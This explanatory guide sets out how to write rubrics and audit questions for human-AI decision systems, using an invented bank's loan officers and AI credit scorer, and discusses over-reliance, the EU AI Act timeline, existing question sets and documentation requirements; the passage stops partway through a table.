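# Designing a Rubric to Audit Human-AI Decision Systems

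## What a human-AI decision system is and what the four-part rubric asks

A human-AI decision system consists of an AI that recommends an action or scores a case, the people who decide with it or supervise it, and the interface and rules that connect them. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and hospitals to read scans. An audit has to cover the people and the interface as well as the AI, because all of them affect the decision. The rubric breaks four broad goals (transparency, oversight capability, user experience and real-world performance) into specific conditions and describes the evidence required for each score.

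### The system and the people in it

Researchers also call these systems "hybrid". *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, sorts them by how closely the person and the machine work together. In the simplest and most widely used arrangement, "human overseeing", the machine makes a prediction and a person accepts it or substitutes their own. In "learning to abstain", software routes each case to either the machine or the person. In "learning together", the person and the machine correct each other over repeated rounds.

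For human overseeing, Punzi and colleagues write the person's job as a function with two possible values:

$$\pi(x, \hat{y}, z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{accept the machine's prediction } \hat{y} \\ 1 & \text{reject it and decide oneself} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the information about the case and $z$ is the expertise that the person brings to it. This expertise is the reason to include a person at all. Someone who knows nothing relevant beyond what the machine has already used, or who has no time to apply what they know, contributes little beyond formal approval.

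A hypothetical bank, for example, buys its AI from a software company. The AI scores each loan application from 0 to 100 using the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. It recommends approval at 60 or above and refusal below that. A loan officer sees the file, the score and the recommendation on one screen, and then decides. The officer may go against the recommendation but has to type a reason.

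The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops the AI system, and the bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A bank that trained its own model would be both. The loan officers are the *overseers*, whom the bank has assigned to monitor the AI's outputs and intervene when an output is wrong. The applicants are the *affected persons*, who never see the screen but have the most to lose from the decisions.

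### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

Suppose the bank gives the same 1,000 test applications to two of its branches, North and South, and knows the right answer for each one. These numbers are invented too.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that were right | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrode | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations that officers overrode | 20 of 900 | 70 of 900 |
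| Final decisions that were right | 940 of 1,000 | 840 of 1,000 |

An auditor who tested only the AI would record 90% accuracy for both branches. But North's officers are four percentage points more accurate than the AI would be alone, and South's are six points less accurate. South's officers followed the AI in 90 of the 100 cases where it was wrong, which is *over-reliance*. They also rejected more correct advice than North's officers did, so telling them to trust the AI less would not fix the problem.

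This pattern occurs in practice. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, cites several studies in which people judged a case correctly, saw the AI's advice, and switched to a wrong answer. The usual accuracy scores don't capture these errors because they measure the model's output, not how people act on it. Asking the officers whether they trust the AI is a poor substitute for watching them. Lee reports that stated trust only weakly matches behaviour, with people following advice they say they distrust when they are short of time, and ignoring advice from an AI they say they trust when a case is critical or ambiguous.

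Most available measures still assess the AI. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 791 measures for responsible AI, found that 453 (57.3%) assess the model and 337 (42.6%) assess its output, with some counted under more than one heading. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the same measures and puts the share that assesses the full system at 3%, or about 24 measures. Fifteen of these concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption, which leaves perhaps nine for everything else. Measures of the interaction between the user and the output are more common, but 81 of them measure trust, which Lee finds is a weak guide to what people do.

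Auditors also treat a model's accuracy or specificity as the performance of the whole system. Davis and colleagues found this in many of the 58 documents on AI audits they reviewed, even though they had chosen documents that looked beyond the model. One study was described as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only properties of the model such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that it flags. The patient's treatment depends on what the dermatologist does after seeing the flag, which these properties don't measure.

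The auditor still needs to know the AI's own accuracy. Without the AI's 90% to compare with South's 84%, the auditor couldn't tell whether the bank should retrain the model or the officers.

### What an audit is, and what a rubric adds to it

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically of compliance with standards set in advance. Auditability refers to the features and processes of a system that make an audit possible. If the bank kept no record of what the AI recommended, its auditability would be low however well it lent, because nobody could later tell which decisions followed the AI and which overrode it.

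Davis and colleagues take three conditions for an audit from aircraft certification: the auditors come from outside the organisation, the process follows a standard and leaves a trail, and the evidence comes from the same level as the requirement. A requirement on the whole system therefore calls for a test of the whole system. The bank would break this last condition if it offered the AI's 90% as proof that the bank makes good lending decisions. The background to their argument is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Incident analyses found that the manufacturer had updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and that pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the gap in pilot training.

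A rubric gives the auditor a standard to follow. A *principle* is a broad goal, such as oversight capability. A *criterion* is one specific condition the system must meet under a principle, such as officers stopping the AI's wrong recommendations. An *audit question* tests one criterion and can be answered from named evidence: "In a test with known errors, what share of the wrong recommendations did officers override?" An *anchor* is a written description of what earns a given score.

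The anchors are what set a rubric apart from its neighbours. In a guide for teachers, who have used rubrics for far longer than AI auditors have, the Australian National University separates them from checklists, which call for a yes or a no, and from rating scales, which call for a place on a scale without describing what each place means. Here is the same concern at the bank in four forms, with invented thresholds:

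| Form | What the auditor works from | Result for the two branches |
|---|---|---|
| List of principles | "People should keep control of lending decisions." | Anyone's guess |
| Checklist | "Can officers override the AI? Yes or no." | Yes for both |
| Rating scale | "Rate the officers' control over the AI from 0 to 3." | Depends on the auditor |
| Rubric | "0: officers cannot override. 1: in a test, they override under a quarter of wrong recommendations. 2: a quarter to a half. 3: more than half." | North 3, South 1 |

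A checklist is still the right tool for some items. The Australian National University recommends checklists for non-negotiable criteria, such as following a safety procedure. Whether the bank logs its decisions at all is probably one of those criteria.

A bare list of principles is much less useful to an auditor, mainly because its terms can mean many different things. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that the audits in their review set out to assess, about seven per document. One document used "trust" as a heading for fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Two auditors could therefore inspect entirely different things and both truthfully report that they had audited trust.

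### The 2023 proposal

The four principles come from Mantri and Sasikumar's *Trustworthy Hybrid Decision–Making*, a short paper addressed mainly to regulators. It appears among the posters in the programme for *The First Workshop on Hybrid Human-Machine Learning and Decision Making*, held in Turin on 22 September 2023 as part of the machine-learning conference ECMLPKDD. The paper's two worked cases are an AI that assists bank loan officers and an AI that supports physicians in diagnosis.

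Mantri and Sasikumar would have regulators evaluate such a system at three levels:

- **The AI itself.** Regulators look at its transparency, its explainability and its accuracy on representative data.
- **The interface and the interaction.** They check whether recommendations and explanations reach the person clearly and with their uncertainties, whether the person can correct the AI, whether those corrections go into improving it, and whether anyone monitors how well the person and the AI perform together.
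- **Live performance.** They audit the system with real people on the job, using outcomes, exceptions and feedback, because test data cannot capture every difficulty that comes up in practice.

An auditor examines the levels for the qualities that the four principles describe. For each principle, the proposal includes a requirement that regulators could impose, and the right-hand column below applies it to the invented bank.

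| Principle | What regulators would require | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of the AI system and of the interface design | Which data the AI reads, who set the cut-off at 60, and why |
| Oversight capability | Mechanisms that explain the AI's recommendations, so that people can judge them | The main reasons for a refusal, next to the score |
| User experience | Guidelines for presenting information and choices, so that the design supports human decisions and does not replace them | Whether the screen preselects the AI's answer |
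| Real-world performance | Monitoring of results and experiences over time, in cooperation with stakeholders | Monthly figures on overrides, missed repayments and complaints |

The row on oversight is the weakest. An explanation may help an officer judge a recommendation, but an officer who has no authority to reject it, or only four minutes per file, still can't exercise oversight. Lee cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance by making the AI's advice seem more certain than it is. The proposal also treats maintaining user trust as a sign of good live performance, which is doubtful because users' trust doesn't always match their behaviour. An audit of oversight therefore needs evidence of what officers can do, and what they actually do, when the AI is wrong.

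A larger gap is that Mantri and Sasikumar describe their framework as a set of "structured rubrics" and mention refining the "rubric questions" after mock audits, but print neither the questions nor the score levels. Nobody else can apply the rubric as published or test whether two auditors using it would agree. They also state in the abstract that humans and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but the results section contains no such comparison. It reports only findings from the two cases and the opinions of experts and officials on the framework, which ranged from lukewarm to favourable. The paper offers a reasonable way to divide up the subject, but the criteria, audit questions, evidence and anchors have to come from elsewhere.

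### The law and its timetable

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, now gives such audits legal weight. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains that high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market, be monitored afterwards, and be assessed again after any substantial modification. According to the National Law Review, AI for credit assessment and employment falls under the Act's Annex III, a list of stand-alone high-risk uses, while AI inside medical devices falls under the rules for products already covered by their own safety legislation.

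The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone uses (Annex III systems) and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The preamble explains that both the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise compliance were late. The Act also does not fill the gap left by the 2023 proposal. Davis and colleagues observe that it calls for audits of quality management but offers little guidance on where in a system to audit, who should take part, or which qualities to evaluate.

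The amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented bank operates in the EU and its AI is running before December 2027, the high-risk duties may not apply to it until the software company significantly changes the AI's design.

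People will disagree about when that has happened. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that its provider repeatedly retrained overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers modified it through a separate channel. The provider insisted it was still the same system, but many clinicians thought it needed a full reassessment. An auditor at the bank would face the same dispute as soon as the AI was first updated, so the audit report has to record which version the auditor examined and what the bank was using it for.

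## Turning a principle into an audit question

The 2023 proposal names four principles but includes no audit questions, so an auditor using it has to write them. This takes six steps, which the table shows in order for the invented bank. The threshold in the last row is also invented.

| Step | What the auditor writes down | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The broad goal | Oversight capability |
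| Definition for this use | What the goal means for this system and these people | Loan officers notice when a recommendation is wrong and change the decision before the applicant hears of it |
| Criterion | One condition that the system must meet | Officers override most of the AI's wrong recommendations |
| Audit question | A question that tests the criterion | "In a test with known errors, what share of the wrong recommendations did officers override?" |
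| Admissible evidence | What the auditor will accept as an answer | Test results for each branch, which the auditor takes from the decision log. Training slides and managers' statements don't count |
| Failing answer | The result that fails the criterion | Half or fewer at any branch, or no test results |

The definition is easy to skip because the principle already sounds clear. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) report that participants in their early training pilots struggled to match an ethical concern to the requirement it came under. A worry about automated reporting in healthcare could belong to human oversight or to technical robustness, depending on the system and on who was judging. Suppose the bank's AI refuses too many self-employed applicants and the officers accept its decisions. One auditor could count that as a failure of oversight and another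 as a failure of real-world performance, or neither might record it because each expects the other to.

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* has useful rules for the evidence step. (It is a separate work from the review of 791 measures with the same main title.) The index scores AI companies on how far affected people can shape their systems, and it credits only evidence that is observable, verifiable and consequential. The evidence must include a document with a date and a lasting address, which shows that the practice allocates decisions, imposes a process or records a change. The index gives no credit for private assurances to the assessors, statements of principles without a mechanism, or advisory bodies without a charter, a membership list, a meeting schedule and outputs.

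The index also requires public evidence, which wouldn't work at the bank because its decision logs contain applicants' financial information. The other rules would work well there. Under them, the bank would earn some credit for a dated log of overrides with the officers' reasons, but none for a policy stating that "officers retain full discretion".

The auditor should write down the failing answer before seeing any results. If South's 10 out of 100 comes in first, someone at the bank will argue that its officers override "selectively" and that 10 is a reasonable number. A question that no answer can fail may still start a good discussion, but it can't support a finding. (How to set pass marks and score levels is a matter for the scoring stage.)

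### Why the definition comes before the indicators

Nobody can observe oversight directly, so an auditor uses clicks, typed reasons and timestamps to infer how well the officers oversee the AI. Social scientists face the same difficulty with socioeconomic status, an example Jacobs and Wallach use in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They call this kind of thing an unobservable construct, and a *measurement model* is the statistical link between the construct and observable data. They look for mismatches between the two.

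*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this thinking to AI. It adapts a four-level framework from Adcock and Collier (2001). Its running example is measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups.

| Level | Demeaning text | Oversight at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Any text that might demean any group | Anything anyone means by "human oversight" |
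| Systematized concept: an explicit definition with indicators | Chosen groups, and counts of specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal | Officers correct wrong recommendations and leave right ones alone; one indicator for each |
| Measurement instruments: the tools that produce the numbers | Annotators, guidelines with examples, a rule for adding up the counts | A test with known errors, an export from the log, a rule for combining the indicators |
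| Measurements | The number of patterns in each output | At North, 60 of 100 and 20 of 900 |

The definition and the criterion in the six steps belong to the systematized concept, while the audit question and the evidence belong to the instruments. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instruments. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

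The bank could make the same jump by deciding that it will measure oversight by how often officers override the AI. That figure is already in the logs and needs no test. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and $f$ the share of right ones that they override. The overall override rate is then

$$r = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

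The override rate is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.022 \approx 0.08$ at North and $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.078 \approx 0.08$ at South. Both branches overrode 80 recommendations in 1,000, so they would score the same on the indicator, even though North's officers improved on the AI and South's made things worse. A two-part definition would have made it clear from the start that one number was not enough.

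Another reason to settle the definition separately, according to Wallach and colleagues, is that people without technical skills can then debate it. In their example, members of the groups concerned might point out that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". In the bank's case, an association of borrowers may well object to a definition that treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as the same kind of error. If the auditor agrees, the indicator is easy to split before anyone has built the test.

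Wallach and colleagues expect people to return from later steps to revise the definition when cost or feasibility requires it. If the bank can afford only 200 test files, it will have to narrow a definition that needs separate results for six kinds of applicant.

Their position paper argues from examples and does not compare evaluations designed with and without an explicit definition. They also deny that better measurement will inevitably lead to better systems. The bank will probably find the arithmetic of the override rate more convincing.

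### Four kinds of question

Audit questions differ in how much a good answer proves. An existence question asks whether something is there, and an adequacy question asks whether it is good enough for its purpose. A behaviour question asks whether people act as the designers intended, and an outcome question asks whether the results are better. The examples below apply all four types to the bank's override function (the "yes" answers on adequacy are newly invented).

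| Kind | Question | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can officers override the AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy | Can they do so alone, in the time they have for a file? | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour | How often do they override it when it is wrong? | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Outcome | How many final decisions are right, against 900 for the AI alone? | 940 | 840 |

An auditor who stopped after the adequacy question would pass both branches. Stopping after the behaviour question would also be a mistake. If North's officers had caught the same 60 errors but also overridden 100 correct recommendations, they would still have passed on behaviour, even though they would have made only 860 right decisions, fewer than the AI alone.

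Outcome questions are closest to what applicants and the bank care about, but they take the most work to answer, and their answers reveal little about causes. When South comes out at 840, the auditor needs the other kinds of question to find out whether the officers lack authority, time or knowledge.

### Why rubrics drift towards existence

Most published questions about oversight are still about whether a safeguard exists. The best-known set in Europe is the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for organisations to assess themselves. One question is whether the AI system could lead its users to over-rely on it, and the follow-up is whether the organisation put procedures in place to avoid that. The bank could truthfully answer yes to the follow-up after sending its officers a one-page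 memo.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports that the developers of AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from images of the teeth, assessed it with ALTAI. Human agency and oversight received the lowest of the seven scores, 3.66. The developers responded that AgeX only assists dental experts, who make the decisions, and added a disclaimer affirming respect for human autonomy. The disclaimer may be accurate, but it doesn't help a dentist notice a wrong estimate.

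Part of the explanation is that it is easy to check whether a document exists, whereas a question about behaviour requires a test, staff time and a set of cases with known answers. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and found them concentrated on transparency, fairness and robustness. It concludes that tools exist for "what is easiest or most demanded". The counts rely on the OECD's own labels and can't show whether ease or demand explains the pattern, but either would pull a rubric in the same direction.

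Researchers have also done less work on measuring the human side. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found many established metrics for fairness but few for most other principles. They define human control as the system's ability to *allow* intervention, a definition that South's override button satisfies. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, likewise conclude that assessing technical qualities such as robustness may rely on established tests, while assessing human-centred ones often calls for ethical, legal and cultural judgement.

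Who has to answer the questions also matters. A provider can describe the override button it designed, but it can't observe how a bank's loan officers use it. A set of questions that only the provider answers will therefore lean towards design and documentation. Questions about users' behaviour have to go to the deployer.

### One principle worked through

A first draft of a rubric often includes a question like "Is there meaningful human oversight of lending decisions?" This question has no agreed meaning, and the bank's managers would answer yes. The table replaces it with five questions that an auditor can check, each shown beside a bad wording of the same idea. Two of the questions use a *seeded-error test*, in which reviewers receive cases that include AI recommendations known to be wrong. All thresholds in the table are invented.

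| Bad wording | Repaired question | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can officers override the AI?" | Can every officer record an override without anyone else's approval? | The access settings, and officers doing it on the live screen while the auditor watches | Any officer cannot |
| "Do officers have enough time to review recommendations?" | What share of files did officers decide in less time than a full check takes? | Three months of screen logs, and a timed trial of full checks | More than 10% |
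| "Have officers received training on the AI's limits?" | Given 20 files, five of them unlike any that the provider tested the AI on, how many of the five does each officer pick out? | An exercise that the auditor sets and marks | More than one officer in ten finds fewer than four |
| "Are there procedures to prevent over-reliance?" | In a seeded-error test, what share of the wrong recommendations did officers override? | Test results for each branch | Half or fewer at any branch |
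| "Does human review add value?" | On the same test files, were the officers' final decisions right more often than the AI's recommendations? | Final decisions, recommendations and the known right answers | No more often, at any branch |

A rubric designer can check a question's wording by imagining an organisation with bad oversight and asking whether it could honestly give the passing answer. South could honestly pass all five questions on the left, because its officers have a button and a training certificate, and its managers believe the officers have enough time and add value. It fails the two repaired questions that use the seeded-error test.

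Each bad wording has a different fault. "Enough time" gives no standard for comparison, so the repaired version adds one from a timed trial. The training question covers only attendance, but officers need to be able to recognise a file that the AI is likely to get wrong. "Add value" invites people to give an opinion on their own value. Another common fault, which the table avoids, is to put two conditions into one question. If a rubric asks whether officers are "trained and authorised" to override the AI, a bank that has trained its officers but given them no authority cannot answer accurately.

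Some of the repaired questions can still be gamed. An officer who opens a file and leaves the desk will record a long review time, so a long time means little without a good result on the seeded-error test. A short time is more informative, because nobody can complete a ten-minute check in two minutes. The five questions also don't cover whether the bank can switch the AI off when it malfunctions, and a full rubric would need a question on that.

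### Four existing question sets

Besides ALTAI, an auditor can start from three other sets of questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, merges the questions from five existing frameworks. The US standards agency NIST publishes a Playbook to accompany its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and the part called *Measure* covers measurement. The newest set is HR-RAI, a toolkit for AI in recruitment, which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) present in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

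| Set | Intended use | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Self-assessment in any sector | Seven requirements; 11 main questions on human agency and oversight, five of them on oversight | Mostly yes or no, with follow-ups |
| Responsible AI Question Bank | Risk assessment in any sector | 245 questions in 26 risk categories | Mostly yes or no, on three levels of detail |
| NIST Playbook | Voluntary risk management in any sector | Four functions; 12 suggested actions and five questions under the first heading on measurement | Actions to take, and open questions to document |
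| HR-RAI | Providers of recruitment AI under the AI Act | 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions | Legal requirements, each with open and yes-or-no questions |

ALTAI was piloted with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's page on the list. Its stated purpose is to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and the expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with the seven requirements, so it is a poor source of audit findings, though it covers many topics for its length.

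The Question Bank began with 382 extracted questions, which Lee, Perera and colleagues condensed to 293 and, after trying them out, to 245. They arrange the questions in a hierarchy, so that answers to detailed questions combine into a rough measure for the broader question above them. They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can foster a "checkbox mentality" and recommend also asking for evidence and asking about quality, though measuring quality was not the main focus of their study.

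NIST's Playbook questions are hard to fail because they call only for a description. For example, "To what extent do the metrics provide accurate and useful measure of performance?" has no wrong answer. The Playbook's suggested actions are more useful to an auditor. They include defining acceptable limits for the system's performance, and defining metrics for its operators' competence and assessing them regularly. NIST is updating the AI RMF and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

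*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports that Canada's impact assessment for automated decisions in government scores answers to its closed questions in real time, and that government institutions must publish the results. The software can score answers instantly only because it accepts them as given, so an auditor would still need to check them.

### HR-RAI in detail

Academics in Pisa and staff of a partner bank wrote HR-RAI. It covers Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the technical documentation, and Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main technical duties for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. Each legal requirement becomes one or more checklist items, and each item has one to 22 guiding questions, five on average. A provider has to show that it satisfies every item, and the questions help its developers and compliance staff find the evidence.

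Each question is numbered by the provision of the law it covers, so question 13.3.b.18 is the eighteenth question on Article 13, paragraph 3, point (b). If the answer is bad, the auditor can name the exact duty in doubt, and two auditors can be sure they mean the same question. The scheme depends on careful editing. Questions 9.5.c.6 and 9.5.c.7, which belong to paragraph 5, also appear under paragraph 2 of the same article.

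The evidence column is the most useful part for anyone writing a rubric. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues take seven questions about the scoring of candidates, explain why each matters for compliance, and list documents that could support an answer. One question is which candidate features the provider assumes will predict job performance. Suitable evidence includes the instructions given to the language model and the results of ablation tests, in which developers remove details from a CV and see how the score changes. The column separately marks evidence available only for open models, since a provider that builds on another company's closed model may not have it. But the other 481 questions have no evidence column, and even the seven have no defined failing answer.

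The 40 questions on human oversight (Article 14) are a fair sample of the rest. Eighteen open with a yes-or-no question and 22 with a who, what, which or how question. A provider can fail some of them, such as whether overseers can override outputs beyond predefined exceptional cases, or whether the provider has supplied instructions for carrying out oversight measures. Others invite the provider to think, such as "What alternative explainability (XAI) methods could be adopted?" and the question about when it would be appropriate not to use the system. None of the 40 covers how often overseers reject the AI's output when it is wrong.

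Whether a question is yes-or-no or open doesn't reliably show whether a provider can fail it. One yes-or-no question in the data section is whether assumptions about "successful" past candidates might perpetuate historical bias. A provider that answers yes has thought about the problem, while one that answers no may never have looked, so an auditor can't count either answer as a failure. An open question can also lead to a test. Under HR-RAI, the provider states its threshold for an appropriate level of accuracy and explains how it chose that threshold. An auditor can then test the system against it.

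Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether the toolkit improves systems or makes assessments more consistent. Affected people and civil society organisations had no part in writing the toolkit.

### Long or short, general or specific

A long set of questions makes the auditor less likely to forget something and less free to ask only about familiar topics, but it takes more time. For the Question Bank's case studies in 2023, Lee, Perera and colleagues interviewed the teams of eight AI projects for 90 minutes each, asking three to five questions per ethical principle. If they covered all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, they asked 24 to 40 questions per interview, or about one every two to four minutes. At that pace, the 488 questions of HR-RAI would take roughly 18 to 31 hours of interviews, not including time to check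 documents.

Lee, Perera and colleagues don't seem to use their long question sets whole. For a later project with 28 companies, they selected and customised five to ten questions for the interviews, and chose 42 for a more thorough assessment. This seems like the right way to use a long set. The bank's auditor could go through all 488 questions, strike out those that don't matter for lending, and rewrite perhaps 30 of the rest to specify the evidence needed and a failing answer. The auditor or the bank might quietly drop the awkward ones, though, so it would help to follow NIST's suggestion to document any risk that an organisation will not measure, with the justification, along with the metrics it considered but did not use.

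General question sets let a regulator compare a bank with a hospital, but some of their questions will not fit every system. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) tries to use ALTAI to assess SMIRK, a driver-assistance system, and finds that several of the oversight questions do not apply. Such a system mostly exchanges information with other parts of the car, and a driver shouldn't have to deal with messages from dozens of subsystems. The study recommends moving the questions about direct human interaction to a separate section.

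Question sets written for a specific field can reveal problems that a general question is too vague to catch. HR-RAI includes a question on whether the provider treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent. A bank has the same problem with credit histories from abroad, but an auditor wouldn't find it by asking whether the data are "of high quality". An auditor adapting HR-RAI for the bank could keep its oversight questions largely unchanged, because the legal duty is the same for lending as for recruitment, but would have to drop many of the questions about CVs and job descriptions. The auditor would also have to write the behaviour and outcome questions on oversight from scratch.

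### The objection to indicators

Some critics reject the idea of turning principles into audit questions. Prégent and Grinbaum, who use a checklist in their own training, summarise the critics' argument that ethical judgement does not reduce to a fixed set of questions because what a requirement means depends on the context. For example, a camera raises different issues in a prison than in a school. There is also a risk that people who complete the checklist will believe they have met the requirement.

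They reply that a checklist should start a discussion. They present theirs as deliberately incomplete, have groups debate it, and expect participants to adapt and add to the questions. That suits a training course, but an auditor has to finish with a finding that the bank can't dismiss just by debating it.

The six steps answer the point about context differently, because the definition is written for one system and one group of people, and a hospital would write a different one. Wallach and colleagues add that measuring an abstract concept always means choosing which of its meanings to include. If nobody writes indicators, each auditor makes that choice privately, and neither the bank nor the applicants can challenge it.

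This reply works well for catching errors and less well for something like dignity. A refused applicant may want to know that a person considered their circumstances, even if the decision would have been the same. An officer could catch 60 of 100 wrong recommendations without considering any applicant's circumstances. The auditor could count how often officers open the applicant's covering letter, but an officer can open a letter without considering it, and officers will open every letter once the bank knows about the indicator.

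A written finding is probably better than a score for a value of this kind. The auditor could interview refused applicants, report what they said, and use NIST's advice to explain why there is no number. Managers will find an unscored finding easier to ignore, so it should appear next to the scores and not in an appendix.

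## Transparency: which documents to require and how to check them

Much of the evidence on transparency comes as documents, which makes this principle easy to audit badly. The software company could send the bank's auditor 400 pages about a version of the AI that no branch has used since last year. The auditor therefore needs a list of documents to demand and a way to check each one against the system that the loan officers actually use. (Explanations of individual decisions, such as the reasons for one refusal, raise separate problems.)

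### Five documents to demand

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Contents at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider | Authorities, certifiers and, by agreement, auditors | The AI's data, design, tests and accuracy |
| Logs | The software, automatically | Auditors, investigators, the bank's managers | The score, recommendation, decision and typed reason for each file |
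| Instructions for the deployer | The provider | The bank's managers and officers | What a score means and when to distrust it |
| Public documentation | The provider and the deployer | Applicants, journalists, researchers | What the AI does and how to challenge a decision |
| Record of interface design | Whoever designs or configures the screen | Auditors, later designers | What officers see, in what order, and why |

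The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logging (Article 12) and instructions for the deployer (Article 13). A rubric can require all three of other systems, including those the 2026 amendment exempts.

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The intended readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law. Neither the bank nor an auditor it hires is among them, so the bank's purchase contract should guarantee access to the file. Smaller providers may use a simplified form, so a short file from a small software company isn't a fault in itself.

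The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents of the technical documentation under nine headings. For a lending audit, the most useful items are probably the key design choices and the reasons for them, the AI's accuracy for specific groups of people, the signed and dated test reports, and the changes the provider has made since launch.

Article 12 is much less specific. It requires a system to allow automatic recording of events but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. For each decision, the bank should log the version numbers of the model, the cut-off and the screen. Otherwise the auditor can't match a decision to the documents describing the system that produced it.

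Most templates leave out the record of interface design, although the 2023 proposal would have regulators require it. Annex IV requires only "a basic description of the user-interface". It also requires an assessment of the measures needed for human oversight, where a conscientious provider could explain its screen design, but a screenshot and a paragraph would probably satisfy the wording. A useful record would contain a dated picture of each screen, the order in which officers see the file and the score, any preselected answer, the steps needed to accept or override a recommendation, and the reasons for these design choices. At the bank, officers have to type an explanation only when they override the AI. The record should show whether anyone considered how that extra work might affect decisions.

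### NIST's templates and what they leave out

For public documentation, an auditor can start from NIST's draft standard AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which provides one template for datasets and another for models.

| Field | Dataset template | Model template |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors, such as name and version | Required | Required |
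| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Not included | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A document that only identifies the model could conform to the basic template. The draft's default *profile*, an extension of the templates, adds more detailed fields and more requirements, but an organisation may choose a different profile. A profile may make optional fields required, but not the reverse, so an auditor could write a profile for lending that requires evaluation results and adds a field for accuracy by type of employment.

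The templates are voluntary and unfinished. NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the result to the private-sector process that produces international standards.

The draft's scope is a bigger limit for the bank. The draft covers datasets and models, and it defines a model as the architecture and parameters, excluding any later processing of the output. The cut-off at 60 is later processing, so the software company could complete every field of the model template without mentioning the number that determines which applicants the AI recommends for refusal. The officers' screen and the rule about typed reasons are also outside the scope.

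The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-society group, objected to this restriction when NIST published an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, so documentation should cover the whole system, including user interfaces and third-party components. CDT said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to identify system documentation as future work.

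The July draft leaves whole systems to future work. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practice at that level is less mature and that they found no principled way to include some components while excluding others. Those are fair reasons for a standards agency to wait, but a bank's auditor can't. North and South use the same AI, so even a perfect model document would be identical for both branches and couldn't help explain why their results differ. The auditor can use NIST's fields for the model and add the cut-off, the screen and the officers' rules.

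### Three tests for any document

An auditor can test whether a document is complete, whether it accurately describes the deployed version, and whether its readers can use it to answer a set question. Each test takes more work than the one before, because checking completeness requires only a list, checking accuracy requires access to the live system, and checking usefulness requires a group of readers. The table gives two questions for each test, with invented thresholds.

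| Test | Audit question | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
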